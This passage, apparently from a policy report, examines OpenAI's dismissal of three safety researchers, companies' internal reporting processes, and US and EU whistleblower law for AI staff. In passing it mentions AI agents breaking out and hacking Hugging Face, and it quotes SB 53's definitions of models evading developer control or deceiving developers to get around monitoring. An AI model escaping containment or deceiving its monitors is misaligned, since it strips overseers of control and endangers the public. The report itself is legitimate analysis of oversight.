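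OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", the leader wrote. OpenAI said it had circulated the memo on 7 October, a day before the researchers published their letter, so it evidently already knew their recommendations. If the company agreed with the recommendations, it had less reason to punish the researchers for those views. But a company can easily agree with general recommendations, and the memo gave OpenAI's position in a dispute it was already having with the three.

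Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and METR declined to comment on the firings. Altman had promised such evaluators more access on 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals were reported. OpenAI was thus offering outside groups more access while deciding what its own staff could tell them. Korbak or Balesni could have broken a rule that nobody had made clear, in which case both sides could be giving honest accounts.

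### The Signal messages

Later reporting offered another possible reason. Constantin wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, deletes such messages automatically after a chosen time.

This does not quite match Korbak's account. He says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, but Greenblatt worked for Redwood. The company may have treated the two groups as one because they did their review together, or it may have had more than one complaint and told Korbak about only one.

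Reports also differ on what OpenAI thought had leaked. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described suspected leaks of model designs. Bloomberg had reported earlier, according to Nolan, that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A rival could profit from a model's design, and METR and Redwood had no obvious need for it. But they might well have needed to know how OpenAI's internal systems fitted together in order to understand what the agents had done, although the same information could help an intruder. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

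Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and OpenAI had invited Redwood in. However, an employer has good reason to object if staff discuss a confidential investigation on private phones and set the messages to delete. The setting also weakens the researchers' defence, because the deleted messages might have shown that they shared nothing secret. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it had the text of a message or a copy of a document that one of them sent.

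The company may also have been unusually worried about leaks. Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. An arrest like that could make managers sincerely suspicious of private chats with outsiders, even if their suspicions about these three were wrong.

### The letter from House Democrats

When the dismissals were first reported, Casar wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Neither he nor the public knew then what information the three had allegedly shared. The letter he led on 29 October used the slightly more careful phrase "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI to answer 11 groups of questions by 13 November.

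The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted him to keep that pause until independent oversight was in place.

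Specific answers to the first set of questions could do much to resolve the dispute. The requested promise is harder to make, because "safety information" could include a test result that the public ought to know about or details of a security flaw that a criminal could use. A company could hardly promise to tolerate every disclosure of both. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quoted, knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups and doubted that one should.

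A letter from members of Congress does not by itself compel a company to answer, but state investigators can issue subpoenas. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, Nolan reported. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed the company, about the Hugging Face hack. Both inquiries concern the security failures, so they seem more likely to uncover the earlier warning about monitoring than the reasons for three dismissals. If an executive did write that tests had to move fast, investigators looking for the causes of the hack would want that message.

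### Evidence that would separate retaliation from a real breach

Wang's case should be the easiest to resolve. Email logs would show whether she opened the executive's messages after her work no longer required it, and the IT department's records would show whether she had asked for her access to be removed. Her dismissal would look very hard to justify if she had asked repeatedly and stayed out of the inbox, but OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if she had kept reading the executive's email, whatever her views on pacing.

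For Korbak and Balesni, the most useful documents would be the terms on which OpenAI admitted METR and Redwood, and any instructions telling the two researchers what they could share. An independent specialist could compare these with the materials Balesni had edited and whatever Korbak sent to METR. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had cleared Greenblatt to receive information, because discussing the hack with a cleared investigator would be very different from discussing the design of an unreleased model with an outsider.

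Even proof of a breach would not rule out retaliation. A company that wants to remove a critic can search for a broken rule, and most people who handle confidential material for long enough have probably broken one. So the reason OpenAI began investigating these three people matters as much as what it found. It would support the company's account if a routine security alert prompted the investigation, but it would support theirs if the investigation began soon after they had argued with an executive about safety, particularly if that executive had ordered it.

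OpenAI's treatment of other employees would also help show whether it singled out the three for their views. Some of its staff must discuss work with outside researchers, investors or suppliers, and some of them presumably use disappearing messages or still have access to files they no longer need. If the company dismissed people for such things whether or not they had criticised it, it probably did not single out the three. If it usually gave a warning, it would have to explain why it did not warn these three.

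Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns, and predicted it would not. The public would see a private letter only if the researchers chose to publish it, so their privacy would be a weak reason to refuse. A company that expects a lawsuit might still refuse on its lawyers' advice, even if it had a good case.

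## How does a concern move through an AI company?

OpenAI already had a written policy for raising concerns when it dismissed the three researchers. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so AIWI was partly assessing changes it had asked for.

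### Misconduct or a safety concern?

OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and handles the two differently. Misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or bypassing access controls, is behaviour that breaks a law, regulation or company policy, or endangers people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak protection against known misuse, gaps in the launch process, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, its public rules for testing and controlling dangerous capabilities.

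Misconduct and safety concerns overlap. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its rules on testing AI safely as misconduct, but it lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. An employee who discovers that nobody ran a required test usually cannot tell whether a colleague skipped it on purpose.

OpenAI wants employees to report possible misconduct as soon as they notice it, but to try ordinary discussion first with a safety concern and escalate if that isn't working. They may go to the Compliance team at any time. OpenAI also asks people who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This advice is reasonable for someone who has lost a fair argument. But Morton Thiokol's managers could have claimed all three on the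 night before the Challenger launch, and an engineer in Boisjoly's position might read the advice as a reason to stop objecting.

### What happens after a report?

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal department or a security team. For a safety concern that needs more attention than it is getting, the company names only Compliance and the Integrity Line, a reporting service that Compliance runs. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024, and employees can use it anonymously (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an employee who files a report. Staff handling the case can send the employee questions and receive answers through the line without learning who the employee is.

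OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and gives the case to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a policy. If the allegation is serious, the company may notify the board's Audit Committee. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report should hear something within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. After some kinds of complaint, such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may check on them again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

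At OpenAI, Compliance reviews safety concerns in a process that the company says "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance consults specialists and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can leave the decision with them. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline and does not promise to explain the result. The company warns that some employees will remain dissatisfied, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

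This difference makes sense because an investigator can establish whether somebody forged an expense claim, but may be unable to establish whether a model is too dangerous to release. Treating every technical disagreement as a possible offence would also make engineers defensive. But the first employee to flag an AI risk gets a weaker process than one who reports a padded invoice, because it has no deadline and no written check for conflicts of interest.

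OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and harassment, as well as subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone who raised a concern. The company protects anyone who reasonably believes there is a problem, even if they turn out to be mistaken, but not someone who knowingly makes a false report. "Honest feedback or performance management" does not count as retaliation. OpenAI needs some such exception, or nobody who had raised a concern could receive a poor review. But an employee whose coworkers shun them may start to perform worse as a result, as Milliken and colleagues suggested, and the company could then describe the consequences as performance management.

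Employees may also report to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The general policy does not extend this permission to journalists or outside research groups, and an appendix for the European Union allows public disclosure only in limited circumstances. OpenAI also says employees may not disclose trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, improper system access and the use of unauthorised communication channels. These resemble what OpenAI reportedly held against the three researchers. An engineer who discusses a safety concern with an outside evaluator could therefore face a misconduct case.

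### A safety test on an earlier version

Suppose an engineer preparing a launch at OpenAI notices that the biological-weapons test results are from an earlier version of the model. The company trained the model for two more weeks after the test and plans to release it in nine days.

The mismatch may be harmless. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI wrote that it had given outside testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates. Testing an early version is therefore normal. It becomes a problem if nobody tests the final version and the extra training has changed how the model behaves. The engineer has to rerun the test to find out whether the behavior has changed.

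The engineer would probably start by asking the manager in charge of the launch. In the best case, the manager has someone repeat the test and the result is the same. The whole matter takes a day, and no one outside the team hears of it.

The concern could stall first with that manager, who may also be responsible for the release date. OpenAI expects managers to listen and to escalate problems promptly. But the manager who would have to explain a delay also decides whether this problem justifies one. They might reply, sincerely, that two weeks of training rarely changes much. After getting a reasoned answer, the engineer could easily conclude that this is an ordinary disagreement and nothing has gone wrong.

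If the engineer persists, they can go next to Compliance or the Integrity Line. A gap in the launch process and a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework are both safety concerns. If the manager knowingly presented the old result as a test of the final model, that could be misconduct, which would entitle the engineer to a formal investigation. But the engineer's only evidence is two version numbers that don't match. Finding out what the manager knew would take an investigation, and Compliance has little reason to open one without evidence of intent.

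Anonymity may not help much either. If only three people had access to both version numbers, the manager can guess who reported the mismatch.

Compliance would then need a specialist to say whether the difference matters. The people who ran the test probably know it best, and they may not welcome the suggestion that they tested the wrong model. Compliance could choose someone from another team, but the written procedure for safety concerns doesn't require it to.

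The next step depends on what the executives approving the launch knew. If they believed the test covered the final version, they lacked important information, and Compliance should tell them. If they knew about the mismatch and accepted it, Compliance could find that the right people had made an informed decision and close the review. The engineer might still be right that the model is dangerous, but the review mainly examines how the company made the decision.

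A release could also go ahead before Compliance finishes looking into a concern, because nothing in the policy delays the release. The 30-day update for misconduct and the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports could both arrive well after a launch nine days away.

Compliance could refer the case to the Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override that group. The board's committee is harder for leaders to ignore, but the engineer has no clear way to reach it directly. OpenAI told the institute that whistleblowers can report to a board member or committee, yet the policy's list of contacts doesn't mention the board. That list consists of examples and may not be complete.

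The engineer's best chance is probably to send everyone approving the launch a short message that gives both version numbers and asks for the test to be repeated. The approvers could no longer say they had not known, and a specific request is harder to set aside than a general worry, but they would also know which engineer had raised the concern.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also defend the company in any dispute. The 2026 policy puts Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line. That solves the problem only if Compliance is independent of the lawyers, and OpenAI does not say who Compliance answers to.

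### How do other companies handle reports?

Most frontier AI companies have not published a full policy. Outsiders know about the unpublished policies mainly from public codes of conduct and the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute. xAI did not reply in 2026 and Google DeepMind reported no changes, so their answers date from the institute's previous survey, in winter 2025.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Safety concerns covered | Who receives them | Anonymous reports | Deadlines | Retaliation |
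|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Any good-faith concern, including breaches of its safety framework | Managers, Compliance; Compliance can refer cases to a board committee | Yes, with two-way contact | For misconduct only | Defined, with examples |
| Anthropic | In part; its general whistleblowing policy is unpublished | Breaches of its safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Yes, with two-way contact | None found | Bans specific acts |
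| Google DeepMind | Unpublished, apart from Google's code of conduct | Breaches of its safety framework and other credible concerns | Compliance, legal, human resources, a board committee | Yes | By its own account, acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90 | Bans specific acts |
| Meta | Unpublished, apart from a summary in its code of conduct | Breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers, under a protocol still in development | Governance staff, the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | Unpublished | Bans specific acts |
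| xAI | Unpublished | Breaches of the law only | Managers, human resources, legal | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | None | Names no specific acts |
| Microsoft | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The Future of Life Institute does not grade Microsoft, but names it among the large companies that publish yearly statistics on whistleblowing.

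Anthropic would handle the engineer's concern differently. It has a reporting process specifically for breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's public commitments on assessing and controlling dangerous models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. A technical specialist in that role would understand the mismatch between versions more quickly than a compliance lawyer. An employee who suspects the officer of a breach can go to Anthropic's president. But both are senior executives with a stake in the company's launches, and the Future of Life Institute found no separate channel for complaints about Anthropic's executives.

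Anthropic updated this process in February 2026 and told the institute that employees can now make informal inquiries about possible breaches. An employee unsure whether the framework requires a test of the final version could ask before accusing anyone. This might help the first person to raise a concern more than another hotline would, because one reason such people hold back is that they doubt their own reading of the evidence.

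At Meta, under the protocol in development, the report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer. That officer may well be responsible for getting models released, in which case the engineer's first obstacle at OpenAI would reappear at the top of Meta. Judging by xAI's answers, the engineer's concern would probably fall outside that company's policy altogether, since an outdated safety test breaks no law unless a statute requires a current one. So would most of what Devin Kim says he told his managers about Grok. xAI gave those answers about a year ago and may have changed its rules since.

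### How do outsiders rate the policies?

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute examined nine companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai failed. These grades also reflect each company's legal structure and record, so a separate set of scores is more useful for comparing the policies.

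The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most taken from international guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The other four companies each averaged 0.5 or less.

The top three scores are too close to support a ranking. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI promises it in its policy. Full marks on that point would lift its average to 5.6. On the other hand, OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but it sets those deadlines only for misconduct, so an employee with a safety concern gets less than the score suggests.

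Google matched the two companies that publish policies because the institute also gave credit for survey answers. A company that answers generously can therefore outscore one whose rules anyone can read and criticise. Survey answers can also be broader than the rules. One question covered reports made to outsiders when internal channels fail, and it mentioned journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators. OpenAI answered that it fully protects such reports, but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, a much narrower group.

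The policies are weakest on checking whether the system works. No company scored any points for measuring results or for having an outsider certify its system, and only Meta scored for training its staff. OpenAI checks on people 30 to 45 days after they report a concern, but this also earned no points because the institute wanted companies to watch for retaliation for at least a year.

The reviewers thought that several companies had not followed their policies. The clearest example was Meta, which obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks an agreement not to disparage the company. The evidence against other companies is more doubtful. The institute cited OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, but the reason for that dismissal is still disputed. One of its cases against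 Google involved a sales employee, but a London tribunal dismissed that employee's whistleblowing claims.

### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025 AIWI began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 organisations and individuals signed its appeal. According to *Call on AI Companies*, they included the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's review panel. The institute's index is therefore not neutral on whether companies should keep their policies private.

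AIWI first demands that a company publish its whole policy, including who it protects, who investigates and how long they have. AIWI calls this Level 1. Employees could then compare employers before accepting a job, and outsiders could point out gaps, as AIWI did with OpenAI's 2024 version. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that publication has no commercial downside, because a policy contains procedures rather than trade secrets. This seems right for the text of a policy. A company might worry more that a published promise would be used against it in court, which is also part of why publication helps employees.

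OpenAI published its first policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit contracts. Anthropic published only its policy on breaches of its safety framework, in December 2025, without any such pressure. AIWI's scoreboard still lists only OpenAI as having a public policy, perhaps because Anthropic's is partial. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He would not name the company.

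AIWI's second demand, Level 2, is for evidence of how the reporting system performs. A company would publish how many reports it received and resolved, what it changed as a result, how many reporters complained of retaliation and what share of them later left. It would also survey employees on whether they know about and trust the system. No frontier AI company on the scoreboard does this, but it is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

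Anthropic has come closest, though it has not promised to publish regular figures. It has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI reports that the company informally shared some information about use of the system during a review with METR.

Level 2 would be more informative than Level 1, because a company can write a good policy and then ignore it. But the numbers would need careful interpretation. As AIWI itself points out, a low count of reports is not necessarily good news. AI researchers change jobs often, so the share of reporters who leave would have to be compared with departures among colleagues in similar roles who had reported nothing. The 82% figure for corporate fraud lacks this comparison. If a company received only three safety reports in a year, describing the outcomes could also reveal who made them. Companies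 could avoid this by combining several years or pooling their figures with rivals.

To show what is at stake, AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This is weaker evidence against using internal channels than it appears. About three-quarters of the SEC's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had also started inside their companies, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reporters even if reporting internally were no more dangerous than going straight to the regulator.

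### Does informal discussion settle most concerns?

A company could reply that formal policies matter little because engineers resolve most problems by talking. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its policy, saying that safety concerns often take a lot of context to evaluate and are best discussed in the ordinary course of research and launches. AIWI partly agrees, describing research and engineering in *Call on AI Companies* as work that relies on discussion, especially when a concern is less clear-cut than bribery or accounting fraud.

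The argument is plausible. In the invented case, a manager who repeats the test does more good than any hotline, and sooner. A formal report can also turn a technical question into a personal dispute. But ordinary communication failed before the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs that did not reach the leaders who needed them.

Neither story shows how often informal discussion works. The figures AIWI wants would not show this either, because they would mostly cover formal reports. If a company with 3,000 employees received two safety reports in a year, that could be because managers respond well to concerns raised informally or because employees are too afraid of them to speak up.

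A better check would start with the concerns. An outside auditor could take a random sample of 20 launches, search the planning documents and chat channels for objections, and record whether someone answered each one before the release. If an employee had warned that a test was outdated, the auditor would look for evidence that the company repeated the test or explained in writing why it didn't. The audit would miss objections that nobody wrote down, and the company would have to let the auditor read sensitive material.

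Researchers could use an anonymous survey to learn some of what the documents miss. They would ask employees about their last serious safety concern, whom they told, what happened, and whether they thought the response they got was adequate. The survey should include people who recently left, because those with the worst experiences may be among them.

The formal reports would also be useful if Compliance recorded what each reporter had tried first. If most had already raised the problem with a manager weeks earlier, informal discussion would be failing in at least those cases, and the company could measure the resulting delay. If most had told no one, the company would need to find out whether they had been too afraid to speak up or had no suitable person to ask.

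## What does the law protect?

A company largely decides for itself whether it has kept the promises in its reporting policy. An employee who wants a court to decide needs a law that makes the warning a protected disclosure, which is a report the employer may not punish them for making. The United States has no federal law of this kind specific to AI, so protection depends on where the employee works, what they report and whom they tell.

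### Reporting a broken law in California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where the state Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations of a law or regulation. They may report to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation, but they are still protected if they turn out to be wrong.

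The section applies even when finding problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for a safety researcher. It also forbids employers from punishing someone they suspect has made a report or is about to make one. An employee who wins can recover legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, on top of other remedies such as lost pay.

Section 1102.5 does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, and the first person to flag an AI risk often has nothing else to report. An employer may also still act against an employee who breaks its rules on trade secrets, and test results from an unreleased model may well qualify as trade secrets. A company could accept that an engineer was entitled to report a violation and still object to the files attached to the report. Federal trade-secret law stops a company from suing over secrets that someone gives the government in confidence solely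 to report a suspected violation, but that doesn't by itself prevent the company from firing them.

Section 1102.5 also applies to companies that use AI but don't develop it. A loan officer in California who noticed a scoring tool turning down applicants from one district could rely on the section when reporting suspected illegal discrimination. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that people dismissed after raising concerns about AI safeguards may sue under this section or its New York counterpart.

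### SB 53 and the $1 billion threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about lawful dangers, but only if the danger is enormous. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

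- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The threshold applies to a "single incident", so a model that caused a hundred unconnected break-ins costing $50 million each would do $5 billion of damage without reaching it.

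SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A member of a safety team would normally qualify, but an engineer who trains models and notices an alarming log might not. Neither would an employee in California who tested a model outside their job, as Shane Jones did with Microsoft's image generator.

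A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of AI safety incidents but is not on this list. An employee who reported there would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency but requires that they concern a violation of the law.

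The threshold applies only to reports of danger. Covered employees may also report any violation of SB 53's safety rules, however small the likely harm. Those rules require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and they prohibit all frontier developers from making materially false statements about such risks. Breaking a safety promise can therefore violate state law, and any employee may report that violation under section 1102.5, a right SB 53 expressly preserves.

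This makes California's protection wider than it would be under the $1 billion figure alone. Suppose an engineer finds that a biological-weapons test used an outdated version of a model. If the company's framework requires a test of the final version, the engineer can report a violation without estimating how many people might die and without belonging to a safety team. If the framework is vague about versions, the engineer is in a much weaker position. Companies write their own frameworks, so they partly decide how much their employees can safely report.

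Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. Employees need only a good-faith belief to report, and the company must send them a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. A report can therefore take up to three months to reach the board.

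An employee who sues successfully under SB 53 can recover legal fees and use any other remedy in state law. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding. An appeal does not suspend the order. xAI dismissed Devin Kim in September 2025, before any of these protections applied. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports it has reviewed from covered employees, which could provide the first official figures on how often people use the law.

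### Why did California write such a narrow law?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A California Assembly committee analysis listed the trade association TechNet, among others, as opposing the bill unless it was amended, though some groups might not yet have responded to the latest amendments.

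In an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill's author defended applying the bill only to companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. The author argued that these companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and can afford to comply. This is a good reason to exempt a small start-up, but it does not explain why an engineer at OpenAI should have less protection than a safety researcher at the same company.

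A better argument for narrow protection is that broad protection could expose company secrets. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) warned that a law with too broad a scope might let disgruntled employees "steal from their former employers with impunity" and pass technical secrets to competitors. But the paper was defending limits on who may receive a report. SB 53 already confines reports to officials and people inside the company, so protecting more employees would put few additional secrets at risk. It might bring more weak claims from people who had misunderstood a model, although they would still have to show that their belief was reasonable.

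### Danger without a violation in New York

*Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate), section 740 of the state's Labor Law, protects reports of either a violation or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers current and former employees and individual contractors in every industry, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The employee must reasonably believe the violation or danger exists.

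New York used to set a much stricter test for protection. The earlier text in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* protected an employee who reported a danger only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation had created the danger. An engineer who correctly reported a danger but mistakenly believed it came from a legal violation would have had no claim.

Employees may report concerns to a supervisor or a public body, including any member of Congress or of a state legislature. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will not act.

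An employee who wins their case can get their job back or receive pay in place of it, and can recover lost wages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000. The court may add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. However, it may order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

Employers can still contest whether a belief was reasonable, as the defendant did in New York Courts' *Cueto, Nicole vs. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025). An AI engineer might have to defend a prediction based on 20 odd test runs before a judge who has never seen such a test. The engineer would probably find it easier to show that the danger is "specific" than that it is "substantial", because they can describe what the model did. Whether the danger is substantial depends on how likely the model is to do the same thing outside the test, which experts may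 dispute.

### The European Union's wider list of listeners

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers people who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and shareholders. The AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the act itself from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the act's duties for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing the date for whistleblower protection. Postponing those duties would still limit the protection, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply to it.

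To be protected, the reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and the Commission's AI Office has its own channel for reports under the AI Act. The Directive also protects public disclosure if an earlier report to an authority led to no appropriate action in time. An employee may go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach or would expose them to retaliation.

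Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, a court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had a legitimate reason. Each country implements the Directive through its own laws, so compensation varies. A researcher in Paris can use these rules far more easily than a colleague in San Francisco.

The main gap for AI risks is that employees must report a breach to be protected. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a failure to do so could count as a breach. But the act largely exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market. European staff might therefore have the least protection when discussing their company's most advanced internal model.

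### What would the bills in Congress change?

Employees of listed companies already have limited federal protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect them if their disclosure concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a violation of SEC rules. The Act could protect an engineer at Google or Microsoft who reported that the company had misled shareholders about a model's safety, but not one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

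The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover reports of AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. They would need only a reasonable belief that such a problem existed.

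The part on theft would cover a warning like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI. But he got into trouble for sending it to board members, and a court might have to decide whether an outside director counts as someone "working for the employer".

An employee would complain first to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. No contract could remove these rights or force the employee into private arbitration.

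The words "failure to appropriately respond" are the bill's weakest part. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, argues that this wording would require employees to show both a danger and an inadequate response. An employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, as proof that the bill did not protect the report. Both organisations support the bill but want Congress to remove this wording.

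The bill's wording is especially awkward for the first person to raise a concern. When an engineer first tells a manager about a danger, the company hasn't had a chance to respond, so it has not yet failed to respond. A court might read the bill generously, since it would make little sense to protect only people who repeat a warning, but an engineer deciding whether to speak can't count on that.

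Tech Policy Press reported that in June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, so the amendment had a better chance of reaching a vote than a separate bill.

The Great American AI Act, which also contains whistleblower protections, is at an earlier stage. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June to gather comments before introducing a bill. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

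SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so some Californian employees could be worse off if Congress suspended the act's safety rules. Section 1102.5 would probably survive as a general employment law, but employees would have fewer violations to report under it. The effect would depend on the final wording of the federal law and on how strong the new federal protections were.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Grassley's original bill was still in a Senate committee in June (PolicySoup, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Lawmakers were still arguing over the contents of the defence bill in late November, judging by a statement in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). In July Obernolte turned part of his draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on audits, incident reports and transparency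 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. Grassley's bill had equal numbers of sponsors from each party, so Democratic control won't necessarily hurt it, but its supporters may have to repeat 19 months of work.

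### One warning and four possible listeners

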